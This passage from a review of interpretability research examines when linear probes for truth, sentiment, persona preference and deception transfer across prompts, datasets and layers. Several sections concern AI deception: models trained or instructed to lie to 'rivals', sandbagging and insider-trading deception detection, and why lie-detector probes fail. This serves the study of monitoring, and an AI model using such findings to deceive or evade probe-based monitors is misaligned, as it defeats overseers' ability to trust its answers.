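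The two prompts end in different tokens, a full stop and a colon, and this difference alone could change the direction. To test this, Poulis and colleagues replaced the colon with a full stop. The new direction was close to the one from the colon prompt, especially in later layers, and its cosine with the bare-statement direction was almost unchanged, so the punctuation mark does not explain why the two prompts give different directions.

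Their other controls suggest that the word "Answer" causes most of the rotation. When they kept the question but removed "Answer:", so that the probe read the statement's full stop, the direction was again close to the one for bare statements. When they kept "Answer:" but replaced the question with "Green table running bright.", the cosine with the bare-statement direction was low at most layers, though not as low as with the question. Most of the rotation seems to depend on whether the probe reads the end of the statement or a later point where the model is about to answer. There, a direction that separates true from false statements may partly represent the coming "yes" or "no".

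Asking the model for a judgment improves transfer between tasks. With templates that did so, probes trained on two-operation equations had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the three simplest kinds of city statement. Transfer was weak when the equations and statements were both presented without a template. Adding an irrelevant opening did not improve transfer in the same way. The probes could be detecting the model's planned "yes" or "no", since a true equation and a true city statement call for the same answer.

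### Context that rotates and rescales a direction

A passage placed before a statement can also change the direction. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (*How Context Shapes Truth*, 2026) studied this in four instruction-tuned models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, using statements accompanied by text such as fact-checks, film synopses and legal bills. They put each statement into four prompts, which told the model to support or refute it, with or without the passage. At each layer, they took the activation from which the model produces the first token of its reply, and subtracted its value for the false reply from its value for the true one. They then measured the angle θ between the "truth vectors" obtained with and without the passage, and the ratio of their squared lengths.

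In early layers the vectors were nearly perpendicular. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B the angle between them began to fall around layer 9, reached its minimum near layer 15, then stayed flat or rose again, depending on the dataset. Passages that contradicted the model's knowledge rotated the vector more than passages that agreed with it. In Llama's final layer, the contradicting passages rotated it 13 to 22 degrees more than random or mismatched text did.

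The truth vector also usually grew longer. Average squared-length ratios in the final layer ranged from 0.85 to 1.34, depending on the model and dataset. Growth can offset rotation, because in the equal-spread case the frozen probe's SNR is proportional to ‖δ‖ cos θ. A ratio of 1.34 means the vector is about 16 per cent longer, which would offset a rotation of about 30 degrees. Adarsh and colleagues did not apply a frozen probe, so it is unknown whether growth offsets rotation in practice.

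It is also doubtful that these measurements concern truth. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" for a statement reverses its vector both with and without the passage, so the ground-truth labels affect neither the angle nor the length ratio. They measure how a passage changes the difference between supporting a statement and refuting it, whichever is correct.

### When the direction stays but its content changes

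So far, the label of each example has stayed the same when the prompt changed. Some prompts change what the model represents about an example, and a probe that still works correctly can then appear to have reversed.

Gilg and colleagues trained a preference probe for Gemma-3-27B at the end of the user's message, with the model in its default role. They then paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics, supplied a reply that fulfilled each request, and applied the probe at the end of the reply. In the default role, harmful requests scored 4.52 points lower than harmless ones. Under a prompt that cast the model as evil, they scored 1.15 points higher.

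The probe has reversed if the label is harmlessness, but it has transferred successfully if the label is what the current persona prefers. The wording of the conversation does not seem to explain the change. A probe trained on the output of a separate text-embedding model gave a difference of −3.23 in the default role and −1.01 under the evil persona, so the difference moved in the same direction but did not change sign. A prompt for another persona, which claims to have subjective experience, also reduced the difference without reversing it.

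But the effect is not general. The evil persona only brought the difference closer to zero at the end of the user's message and at both positions in Qwen-3.5-122B. Prompts that told Gemma to lie reversed the probe's separation of true and false statements, from 1.9 standard deviations to −1.84 in one case. However, the text-embedding probe also reversed under an instruction to lie, so wording could explain that result.

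If a probe's predictions are reversed on a two-valued label, swapping the labels afterwards turns the failure into a success. The persona interpretation therefore needs independent evidence of what the persona prefers. Gilg and colleagues collected this evidence by having each persona choose between pairs of tasks. The probe's positive correlation with the evil persona's choices, reported earlier, came from those data. In all 42 transfers among seven personas, the probe predicted the target persona's preferences better than the source persona's own preferences did. Transfer between Qwen's default role and a version fine-tuned to be sadistic was close to zero. Swapping labels would not turn a near-zero correlation into a strong one, so these two versions probably represent preferences along different directions.

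Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) provide a useful control in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* by including questions whose answers should not change. They gave Gemma-3-27B yes/no questions followed by either answer and trained a probe at the "Yes" or "No" token to tell factual answers from non-factual ones. After a prompt that declared "opposite day" and gave two examples of inverted answers, the probe's classifications reversed. The model's own accuracy on general questions also fell, from 99 to 12 per cent, so the probe may have been tracking the answer the model was supposed to give.

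They then added opposite-day examples, labelled by factual correctness, to the training data so that the probe's output would no longer flip with the instruction. They replayed a conversation in which a model talks about chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The new probe still ranked factual answers higher on general questions, but it ranked them lower on questions about the conversation's topic. A conversation about the model's consciousness had the same effect.

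The reversal came from a change in how the model represented particular answers. Neither a flipped direction nor a shift in the average activation can explain it, because the general questions kept their sign in the same context. After the chakras conversation, the model's accuracy on the relevant questions also fell from 78 per cent to zero. When two characters in a dialogue argued for and against the model's consciousness, the probe's scores switched back and forth with the speaker. A story about a civilisation inside the sun had very little effect, which suggests that the role matters more than the presence of false statements. As with negated statements, a single AUROC over all the questions could have hidden the reversal.

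### Which labels to score against

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) examines the choice of labels in a simple game. The system prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. In each round, two randomly chosen letters encode the possible answers, so the output letter does not reveal the bit.

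With allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same. A probe trained only on these compliant examples could therefore be a truth probe or a probe for the prescribed answer, and no amount of such data can tell the two apart. With rivals the labels are opposites, so the same probe's scores satisfy

AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for truth

A truth AUROC near zero is thus also a nearly perfect AUROC for the prescribed answer.

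The cosine depends on the labels in the same way. Jayabahu points out that the game resembles Bürger and colleagues' account of negation, with the user's role in place of polarity. In the negation example where the direction that flips is twice as long as the general one, the two truth directions had a cosine of −0.6. With the same proportions here, the ally and rival directions have a cosine of −0.6 for truth but +0.6 for the prescribed answer, because changing the label reverses only the rival direction. The activations are identical in both cases, so the cosine cannot show which label is right.

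The experiments compare probes trained on ally examples alone with probes trained on both roles. All the AUROCs below are for the true bit, measured at the final layer on held-out rival examples.

| Model | Rivals given a false answer | Trained on allies only | Trained on both roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, trained by reward to deceive rivals | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed to deceive rivals | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
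| Llama-3.1-8B, trained by reward, deceives rivals | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained by reward, gives all rivals the same bit | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, trained by reward, gives all rivals the same bit | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

Where the ally-trained probe scored near zero, the activations still encoded the true bit, since another linear probe could read it from them. The last two rows show that training on allies alone does not always produce a probe for the prescribed answer. Those two models never learned to give rivals the opposite bit, and their ally-trained probes mostly tracked the true bit.

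The probes trained on both roles may have reached the perfect scores in the last column by reading a retained copy of the bit, since the prompt states it. They also had about twice as many training examples, including rival examples labelled with the truth. In a harder version, the model has to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. When Gemma-2-9B was instructed to deceive rivals in this version, a probe trained on both roles stayed at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 at a later layer. A simple copy of the prompt would not explain that delay. However, the model gave false answers to only some of the rivals, so this version does not reproduce the clearest case of deception.

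Jayabahu also shows that retraining a probe for each prompt can create an apparent reversal. In a simpler version of the game, without the letter code, Llama-3.1-8B was given 14 variants of the instruction to deceive rivals. Probes retrained on each variant's ally examples had truth AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival examples. A single frozen probe, trained on the ally examples of a reference prompt, scored between 0.875 and 1.000. On the variant with the largest gap, the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986, although both classified held-out ally examples perfectly. The retrained probe is a poor reference here because its training data do not determine which label it learns.

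A researcher can avoid most of this ambiguity by listing the plausible labels before the test: the truth, the prescribed answer, the model's actual answer and the current persona's preference. The target data need examples where these labels differ, and the transfer result should include an AUROC for each label. In Jayabahu's game, the prescribed and actual answers differ only when the model makes a mistake, so if the model never errs, a researcher cannot tell which of them a probe follows. General questions like those Lampinen and colleagues used help show whether the whole direction has flipped or only the content of certain answers. For the expectation-inverted lies described earlier, reporting results for both literal truth and honesty would also reduce the ambiguity.

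The right label also depends on the claim. If the claim is that personas share a preference direction, the label should be each persona's own preference, and the evil persona's higher scores for harmful requests support the claim. A lie detector has to identify false answers whatever role the model is playing, so its label has to be whether the answer is true. A probe that tracks the prescribed answer therefore fails as a lie detector, even if its direction stays the same.

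## Sentiment probes across datasets, layers and positions

Sentiment is a useful comparison for truth because a text's wording often reveals its sentiment. Judging "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" requires some knowledge of geography, whereas "horrible" is negative in almost any review. We should therefore expect sentiment directions to be easier to find than truth directions and to transfer better. Successful transfer is also weaker evidence of a stable concept direction, since two datasets may share the same positive and negative words.

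### Five methods, one set of adjectives

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, generated film reviews from a template, such as "I thought this movie was horrible, I hated it." They fitted a direction to the activations at the adjective in five ways. Two were difference of means and logistic regression. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the activations vary most, and k-means splits the activations into two clusters and takes the line between their centres. Neither uses labels, and k-means found a sentiment direction in GPT2-small from only 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives. The fifth, distributed alignment search (DAS), searches for the direction with the largest causal effect, where swapping its value between a positive and a negative review most changes the model's next word.

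| Method | Cosine with difference of means | Accuracy on web text | Outputs flipped, template reviews | Outputs flipped, real reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 1 | 80% | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression | 0.99 | 89% | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| PCA | 0.95 | 81% | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| DAS | 0.87 | 86% | 100% | 53.5% |
| K-means | 0.83 | 78% | 72.7% | 14.8% |

The cosines and accuracies come from the first layer of GPT2-small, and the flipped outputs come from the best layer of Pythia-1.4B. The directions found by any two methods had a cosine of at least 0.73, while a random direction had a cosine of at most 0.024 with any of them.

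Methods with closer directions do not always have closer accuracies. The logistic regression and difference-of-means directions are only 8 degrees apart but differ by 9 points in accuracy, while difference of means and k-means are 34 degrees apart and differ by 2 points. Each method's accuracy covers only the tokens with its highest or lowest 0.1 per cent of scores, which GPT-4 labelled as positive or negative. The methods were therefore tested on different sets of tokens, and some of the 9-point gap may be sampling noise.

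The causal effects differ much more. On real reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of one-sentence film reviews with human labels, DAS flipped the model's answer over half the time, and the other methods flipped it 12 to 17 per cent of the time. Counting flips exaggerates this difference, because an answer flips only when the swap moves it about halfway to the opposite one. The average shift in the model's output on real reviews was about 43 per cent of the shift on template reviews for both DAS and logistic regression. When DAS used more dimensions, its average shift on real reviews fell from 47 per cent with one dimension to 43 with two and 36 with three, so the extra dimensions probably captured features of the template.

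All five methods used the same adjectives, so their agreement is weak evidence that directions from different datasets would agree. If the positive adjectives happened to be more formal than the negative ones, every method could pick up formality. Sampling noise in the class means would also shift several methods' directions in the same way, keeping the cosine similarities between them high. Tigges and colleagues ask whether they found a universal sentiment direction or only the main component of several directions that the model uses for different sentiment tasks.

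### Layers and negation

The template directions transferred best to real reviews at layers near the middle of the model. Tigges and colleagues fitted and tested each direction at the same layer, so this result doesn't show whether a direction transfers between layers.

Their negation test comes closer to layer transfer. They fitted directions at the first layer of GPT2-small and applied them unchanged at the tenth. In "You never fail", the word "fail" has a negative score at the first layer and a positive one a few layers later. Across 27 such examples, the score changed sign in all of them with the logistic-regression direction, in 24 with difference of means and in 21 with PCA. Later layers therefore seem to write the corrected sentiment along a direction that already represented sentiment at the first layer.

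The sentiment result is only suggestive because it comes from 27 examples in one very small model. The matching test for truth, which would move an early-layer probe to a later layer, is still missing.

### Sentiment stored at commas and full stops

Tigges and colleagues also found sentiment represented at neutral tokens, including commas, full stops and the word "movie". They gave Pythia-2.8B stories, such as one where John hates parties and Mary loves them, and asked how one of the characters feels about an invitation. They then replaced parts of the model's internal representation of the story with values from a version with the preferences reversed.

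| What they replaced | Change in the gap between the two answers' scores |
|---|---|
| The phrase and its comma | −75% |
| The phrase without its comma | −38% |
| The comma alone | −37% |

The commas mattered about as much as the words that express the preference, and punctuation mattered more with distance. The full stop after a preference had 29 per cent of the phrase's effect when the story continued directly, and 115 per cent when 22 irrelevant tokens came in between.

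The test on real film reviews used examples with commas that the model had classified correctly. Removing the DAS direction at every token reduced accuracy from 100 to 62 per cent. Removing it only at commas reduced accuracy to 82 per cent, which is nearly half of that loss, but caused only a quarter of the fall in the gap between the answers' scores. Replacing the entire activation at each comma with an average reduced accuracy to 81 per cent, hardly more than removing the single direction, so most of the information the model used at commas for this task seems to lie along that direction.

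The method fits its directions at adjectives, so the ablation results are causal evidence that one sentiment direction matters at several positions. They don't show how well a frozen probe ranks reviews at a comma or whether its threshold still works there, and a monitoring team would need to know both.

### Different tones and audiences

In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) varied the style of a text while keeping its content fixed. GPT-4o described 221 events, each with a good and a bad outcome, in four tones and for four audiences. In one event, a restaurant changes a reservation time and tells its customers either clearly or badly. The researchers subtracted each negative version's activation from its positive version's activation, and averaged the differences into a shared direction. On held-out events in Llama, Mistral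 and Gemma models, the average differences for the tone and audience texts had median cosines of 0.953 to 0.975 with that direction.

Differences between individual pairs of texts align much less closely with the shared direction than the averaged differences do. The shared direction accounts for only 17 to 30 per cent of the squared length of a typical individual difference, or a cosine of 0.41 to 0.55. Averaging explains this gap. If the rest of each difference varied randomly from event to event, averaging over the 33 held-out events would divide the squared length of that remainder by 33 and raise the cosine to between 0.93 and 0.97, close to the measured values.

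A classifier could recover the tone and audience from the remainder, so it is not all random. But it is perpendicular to the shared direction by construction, so it cannot change the scores along that direction. When Du, Shi and colleagues steered Llama along tone directions perpendicular to sentiment, 150 of 152 outputs kept the requested sentiment. They did not test the shared direction as a sentiment classifier, so their data include a cosine but no transfer accuracy.

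### Texts without emotional words

In *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) tested how much probes depend on explicit emotion words, using eight emotions rather than positive and negative sentiment. One dataset had 80 texts with phrases such as "I was devastated". The other had 96 vignettes that conveyed the emotion only through the situation, such as a table set for two with one plate untouched and an urn beside a photograph.

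| Models | Trained with emotion words, tested without (AUROC) | Trained without, tested with (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 0.81–0.85 | 0.92–0.96 |
| Llama and Gemma, 8–9 billion parameters | 0.92–0.94 | 0.95–0.96 |

The probes therefore detect more than emotional vocabulary. Keeman also argues that training without emotion words gives a purer signal, because probes trained that way transferred better in every model. But the vignettes are harder to classify, even for probes trained on them. In the larger models, transferred probes scored 0.05 to 0.07 lower than probes trained on the target dataset in one direction, and 0.04 to 0.05 lower in the other, so most of the asymmetry in these models comes from the difficulty of the target dataset. In the 1-billion-parameter models, probes trained on explicit words still had a clearly larger drop.

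### From emotions to sentiment

Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) report both cosines and accuracies in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* In two small Qwen2.5 models, they derived a direction for each of eight emotions by taking its mean activation and subtracting the average for the other seven. These eight directions add up to zero, so they span at most seven dimensions. They then fitted difference-of-means sentiment directions on SST-2, the two-class version of the film-review sentences, and on tweets. Between 41 and 67 per cent of each sentiment direction's squared length lay in the space spanned by the emotion directions, compared with about 1 per cent or less for random seven-dimensional spaces.

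They also tried cleaning the emotion directions by removing the main way neutral text varies. At the layers they used, a single direction accounted for over 99 per cent of that variation. The table shows how this affected the accuracy of sentiment probes and the cosine between the sentiment direction and a valence direction, which runs from the negative emotions to the positive ones.

| | Film sentences, 0.5B | Film sentences, 3B | Tweets, 0.5B | Tweets, 3B |
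|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valence cosine, original | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Valence cosine, cleaned | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Accuracy, emotion scores | 81.9% | 79.1% | 88.7% | 90.7% |
| Accuracy, cleaned emotion scores | 81.8% | 78.2% | 88.0% | 90.1% |
| Accuracy, random seven dimensions | 63.1% | 62.0% | 53.1% | 54.2% |
| Accuracy, full activations | 89.1% | 91.3% | 91.7% | 93.5% |

Cleaning raised the cosine sharply in all four cases, while accuracy fell slightly. The cosine describes one fixed valence direction, but the accuracies come from probes trained on sentiment labels. Those probes could weight the eight emotion scores freely and cancel the noisy direction without cleaning, so cleaning did little to help them.

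When Khan and colleagues used the emotion directions without further training, cleaning raised the average AUROC for telling emotions apart from about 0.61 to 0.89 in the larger model. This matches the earlier example in which a small tilt towards a very noisy coordinate spoils a frozen probe. Cleaning would probably also help a frozen valence direction classify sentiment.

The study also shows that random controls can mislead in causal tests. Removing the emotion space lowered accuracy on tweets by more than 9 points, while removing a random space of the same dimension lowered it by less than 1. But the emotion space contained far more of the activation, so removing it changed the activation more. When Khan and colleagues matched the size of the change, removing the emotion space lowered accuracy by 2.4 points more than the control in the smaller model and 1.1 points more in the larger.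 On film sentences, the difference was under 0.7 points and not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

Radwan (2026), in *Nine Emotion Centroids*, tested a fixed valence direction on sentiment. The direction is the main axis of variation among nine average activations, one per emotional category, computed from about 450 short paragraphs. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct it had an AUROC of 0.772 on SST-2, compared with 0.828 for a probe trained on 6,920 labelled sentences. Radwan describes this as 93 per cent of supervised performance, but the signal-to-noise ratio is only 79 per cent as high. The supervised probe also looks weak, since Khan and colleagues' probe on full activations reached 0.959 on SST-2 with a model one sixteenth the size.

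The layer mattered even more in Qwen3-8B. The valence direction performed at chance in the middle of the model and reached 0.787 at layer 31, the best of the five layers Radwan tried.

### Film reviews and product reviews

Khan and colleagues also trained classifiers on film sentences and applied them, without retraining, to 20,000 Amazon product reviews. The classifiers used the emotion scores and the model's output margin, which measures how strongly the model favours the answer "positive" over "negative".

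| Classifier | Amazon accuracy, 0.5B | Amazon accuracy, 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own answer | 92.2% | 94.1% |
| Margin only | 92.1% | 95.9% |
| Margin and emotion scores | 93.6% | 95.9% |
| Margin and random scores | 92.6% | 95.9% |

Transfer was excellent, but the model's own answer accounts for almost all of it. The emotion scores added 1.6 points in the smaller model and nothing measurable in the larger one. With classifiers trained on tweets, they added 0.5 points in the smaller model and subtracted 0.3 in the larger. We also cannot tell how much the change of dataset reduced accuracy without a classifier trained on Amazon reviews.

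The margin-only classifier shows the effect of a misplaced threshold, because logistic regression with a single input can move the threshold but cannot change how the model ranks the reviews. In the 3B model, moving the threshold raised accuracy on film sentences from 81.0 to 91.3 per cent, and part of the gain carried over to the Amazon data.

Ying and colleagues' comparison of linear probes is a cleaner test of internal directions, and its eight general language datasets include IMDB film reviews and Amazon product reviews. They found that the plain cosine hardly tracks transfer on these datasets, but this result pools all 56 ordered pairs. Only two of those pairs run between film and product reviews, and most of the others combine unrelated tasks, such as sentiment and news topics. The pooled fit is therefore weak evidence about whether sentiment directions agree between the two kinds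 of review.

### How the evidence compares with truth

| Test | Truth | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between separately collected datasets | Many pairs, from near zero to above 0.7 | Few; 0.55 to 0.72 between cleaned valence and sentiment |
| Frozen probe on another dataset | Many pairs, from reversal to nearly perfect transfer | Emotion directions at 0.77 to 0.79 on film sentences; film-to-product transfer mostly through the model's output |
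| Negation | Early-layer probes reverse, and later ones can transfer | A first-layer direction usually follows the negation at layer 10 |
| Largest models in the main studies | 70 billion parameters | About 9 billion, apart from Ying and colleagues' review datasets |

The high cosines for sentiment mostly come from comparing methods on the same adjectives or styles within one generated dataset, while the low cosines for truth mostly come from comparing separate datasets, often with different formats and labels. Sentiment may well have the more stable direction, but these cosines do not show it.

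A fair comparison would train a separate sentiment probe on film reviews, product reviews, tweets and restaurant reviews. For each pair of datasets, it would report the cosine similarity between the two probes, the AUROC of the first probe applied unchanged to the second dataset, and the AUROC of the probe trained on that second dataset. It would also need a bag-of-words baseline, because words like "terrible" and "excellent" signal sentiment in both film and product reviews, so even a classifier that doesn't use a language model can transfer between them. Testing the probes on reviews that, like Keeman's vignettes, imply a judgement without such words would then show how much of the transfer depends on the model representing the meaning of the text.

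## What successful and failed transfer prove about a shared direction

Researchers use transfer results to argue that two datasets do or do not share a concept, that the concept has a single direction, or that the model uses that direction. Each argument relies on a premise that the transfer test does not check. Other experiments provide evidence about most of these premises, and the premises often turn out to be false.

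### If a probe transfers, do the datasets share the concept?

The argument from a successful transfer has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A frozen probe separates the target's classes well.
2. Nothing except the concept separates the classes in both the source and the target.
3. Therefore, the probe detects the concept in both.

The second premise is weak because two datasets can also share words, templates or an author. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested how far wording alone could explain the transfers that Marks and Tegmark reported. Garg trained classifiers on the short sequences of words and letters in the source statements, without using a language model, and applied them unchanged to the target statements. The resulting accuracy is a transfer floor, which a probe has to beat before its success is evidence about the model.

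| Trained on | Tested on | Wording only | Probe, Llama-2-13B | Probe, Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of number comparison | Spanish translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Plain and negated city statements | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Plain city statements | Negated city statements | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

In the first two rows the probes beat the floor by at least 46 points, so shared wording does not explain their success. This matters most for the number comparisons, where wording alone predicts truth with 97 to 99 per cent accuracy within each dataset. A probe's accuracy within those datasets therefore shows very little, but the same wording cues are useless on Spanish translations. The floor cannot rule out that the probes track plausibility, as discussed earlier, because a classifier based on short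 word sequences cannot measure how probable a model finds a statement.

The last two rows show that wording can also produce a reversal. A high first number makes "larger than" likely to be true and "smaller than" likely to be false, so the 13B probe's accuracy of 7 per cent may come from this cue rather than from a truth direction that flips. The negated city dataset repeats every city and country from the plain one with "not" inserted and the label swapped, so a classifier that has memorised the original pairs gets the negated statements wrong. This could explain the 70B probe's 37 per cent on negated cities, but it cannot explain every reversal under negation, since Vicidomini found one on held-out facts.

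Patterns in wording can transfer well between datasets. Garg also examined probes that read a user's age, gender or socioeconomic status from conversations in which a language model plays the user. A text-only classifier trained on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested on Llama-2-Chat's was 88 per cent accurate for age (chance is 25 per cent) and 90 per cent accurate for socioeconomic status (chance is 33 per cent). A probe with those scores would seem to have found a stable direction, even though wording alone can produce them. Tsatsos's text-only comparison for harmful requests guards against this mistake.

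A shared template has a similar effect. In *Rift* (2026), probes for lies about geography, science or history transferred between all three subjects with an AUROC of 1.000. But there were only 12 facts per subject, and all the lies came from the same prompt template. *Rift* acknowledges that a stricter test would change the format of the deception as well as the subject.

A probe can also detect the concept together with something correlated with it. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives an example. Let T be 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 otherwise, and let N be the same for the food. A probe with the score T + 0.5N gives every review that praises the service at least 1 and every other review at most 0.5. Its AUROC for service is therefore 1 on any dataset, however food and service are correlated, even though praise for the food adds half a point to the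 score.

Klein trained probes for service sentiment on real restaurant reviews in which food and service sentiment agreed 90 per cent of the time. With Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.966 on test data with the same correlation. Among probes statistically equivalent to it, rewriting only the comments on food moved the service score by 54 to 83 per cent of the gap between the two classes. On reviews where food and service sentiment differed, probes within 0.01 of the best had AUROCs of only 0.44 to 0.69. Such a probe will transfer well to a target dataset with the same correlation, and its AUROC there will not reveal that it relies partly on food sentiment. Balancing the training data removed most, but not all, of this sensitivity.

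Finally, a probe may be accurate because the model has many features, even if the model never learned the concept. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) prove in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that a linear probe can recover almost any smoothly varying property of the input from a large enough set of random features. In their simulation, about 100 units were enough for nearly perfect decoding from an untrained network.

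One experiment tested whether transfer is a stricter criterion, using vision models and two sets of drawings. The two sets showed people and animals in the same layouts but in different styles. A probe learned the figures' positions in one style and predicted them in the other. The table shows the correlation between predicted and true positions, averaged over both directions of transfer.

| Vision model | Trained | Random weights |
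|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B/16 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| DeiT-B/16 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| CLIP-B/16 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.27 | 0.46 |

Transfer distinguishes the trained model from the untrained one for DINOv3 and DeiT, but barely for CLIP, and the untrained ResNet-50 transfers better than the trained one. Position is easy for an untrained vision model because the pixels already contain it, whereas the letters in a statement about Denver don't show whether it is true. The copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights that Bao and colleagues probed stayed close to chance on truth. Still, comparing against an untrained model takes little effort and should accompany any claim that a model has learned the direction.

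### If a probe fails to transfer, is there no shared direction?

A failed transfer does not prove that no shared direction exists, because training on the source can miss one. The probe is trained only to separate the source's classes. If a direction specific to the source separates them better than a shared one, the probe will mostly use the specific direction.

Suppose three coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1 within each class. The class means differ by (2, 4, 0) in dataset A and by (2, 0, 4) in dataset B, so the classes differ along the first coordinate in both datasets, along the second only in A, and along the third only in B.

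| Probe | Weights | AUROC on A | AUROC on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on A | (2, 4, 0) | 0.999 | 0.736 |
| Shared coordinate only | (1, 0, 0) | 0.921 | 0.921 |
| Trained on A and B together | (1, 1, 1) | 0.993 | 0.993 |

A probe trained on dataset A can do poorly on dataset B even when another direction works almost perfectly on both. Ying and colleagues found this pattern in Llama-3.3-70B. Pairwise transfer failed on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies, but a single probe trained on all the datasets performed about as well on each one as the best single-dataset probe, even on those lies. They conclude that domain-general truth directions exist but that training on one dataset did not recover them.

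The result refutes the claim that no single direction works on all of these datasets, but it does not show that the datasets share a feature. If we remove the shared coordinate from the example, the class means differ by (0, 4, 0) in A and (0, 0, 4) in B, and a probe trained on A performs at chance on B. A probe trained on both datasets adds these two unrelated directions, which gives it weights (0, 1, 1) and an AUROC of 0.977 on each dataset.

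This becomes harder with more datasets. If each of k datasets has its own perpendicular direction with an SNR of s, the sum of those directions has an SNR of s/√k on each dataset. With ten datasets, the number Ying and colleagues used, each dataset's own direction would need an SNR of about 7.4 for the sum to reach an AUROC of 0.95. That is possible, since their single-dataset probes were nearly perfect, but nobody has a good estimate of the true SNRs.

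Leaving one dataset out of the joint training is a better test, because the probe cannot learn that dataset's own direction. The available results are less encouraging. Azizian and colleagues' probes did substantially worse on a seventh task after training on the other six. Ying and colleagues' probes, trained on four ordinary types of truth, did only slightly better than chance on sycophantic lies in chat models.

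Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tried to recover a transferable direction without training on the target data. They trained deception probes on role-play dialogues, using activations from layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tested them on insider-trading reports and sandbagging. They used PCA to find the 100 directions along which the role-play activations vary most, then looked for a small subset of them on which a role-play probe would transfer.

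Yoo and Skapars mainly select components with a greedy search. It starts with none and repeatedly adds the component that most improves AUROC on labelled target examples, stopping when no addition improves it by more than 0.001. The weights always come from the role-play data, and the reported AUROC comes from target examples that the search did not use. Their alternative method needs no target data. They gave GPT-5-mini the role-play examples with the highest and lowest values on each component, and had it describe the contrast and rate how useful it would be for detecting deception elsewhere. They kept the 19 components that received the top rating in two runs.

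| Probe | Insider-trading reports (AUROC) | Sandbagging (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play probe, full activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Role-play probe, components rated by GPT-5-mini | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Role-play probe, components from the greedy search | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Probe trained on the target | 0.936 | 0.869 |

With about 15 components, the role-play probe came close to the target's own probe on both datasets. Using fewer dimensions does not explain the improvement, because the same number of components chosen for high variance did far worse. The components the role-play probe weighted most heavily also transferred no better than the full activations. The original probe therefore missed a direction that was available to it.

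Like joint training, however, the greedy search can succeed without a shared feature. Even if the role-play weights had nothing to do with sandbagging, about half of the components would have the right sign for sandbagging by chance, and a search with access to sandbagging labels could keep those and drop the rest. One could check for this by running the same search with a role-play probe for an unrelated property, such as response length.

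The selected components also differ between targets. When Yoo and Skapars ran the search on three targets, no component was selected for all three, and five were selected for two. We would expect this if each target needed its own direction, although greedy searches often select different components when several carry similar information. The components GPT-5-mini chose are better evidence for something general, because it chose them without target labels. They closed 78 per cent of the gap to the greedy search on insider-trading reports but only 25 per cent on sandbagging.

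The sandbagging baseline also shows that failed transfer can depend heavily on the set-up. In the forum study, a role-play probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.157 on sandbagging, a clear reversal. Yoo and Skapars's baseline for the same pair of datasets was 0.606. The forum study took activations about a quarter of the way through the model and Yoo and Skapars about halfway, which may account for much of the difference. We can't tell from either result alone whether the two kinds of deception share a direction.

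### If a probe transfers, is there only one direction?

A probe that works everywhere shows that at least one general direction exists. Further directions could work just as well, and a probe's training gives no sign of them, because it produces only one weight vector. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) looks for the others by removing each direction once it has found it. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) sets out the procedure:

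1. Train a probe and take its weight vector w.
2. Remove the component along w from every activation, replacing x with x − w(w·x)/(w·w).
3. Train a new probe on the result. Its direction is perpendicular to w, since the activations no longer vary along w.
4. Repeat until new probes no longer work, or until there are enough directions.

Ying and colleagues extended this into a procedure they call stratified INLP. They first trained on all their datasets together and removed five directions in turn. They then trained on the fictional, logical, empirical and definitional statements and removed three more, and on the definitional, empirical and fictional statements and removed another six. These counts come from the main text; figures in the appendix give different ones. Finally, they ran the procedure separately on each dataset to find directions specific to it.

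The first general direction correctly classified between 85 per cent (logical statements) and 100 per cent (insider trading) of examples, and the next four also did well on all the datasets. The directions from the last stage were accurate on their own dataset but mostly near chance on the others. Llama-3.3-70B therefore has at least five perpendicular directions that work across these datasets, as well as directions that work on only one. Because a probe can transfer between two datasets even when several directions work on both, a successful transfer cannot establish that there is a single truth direction.

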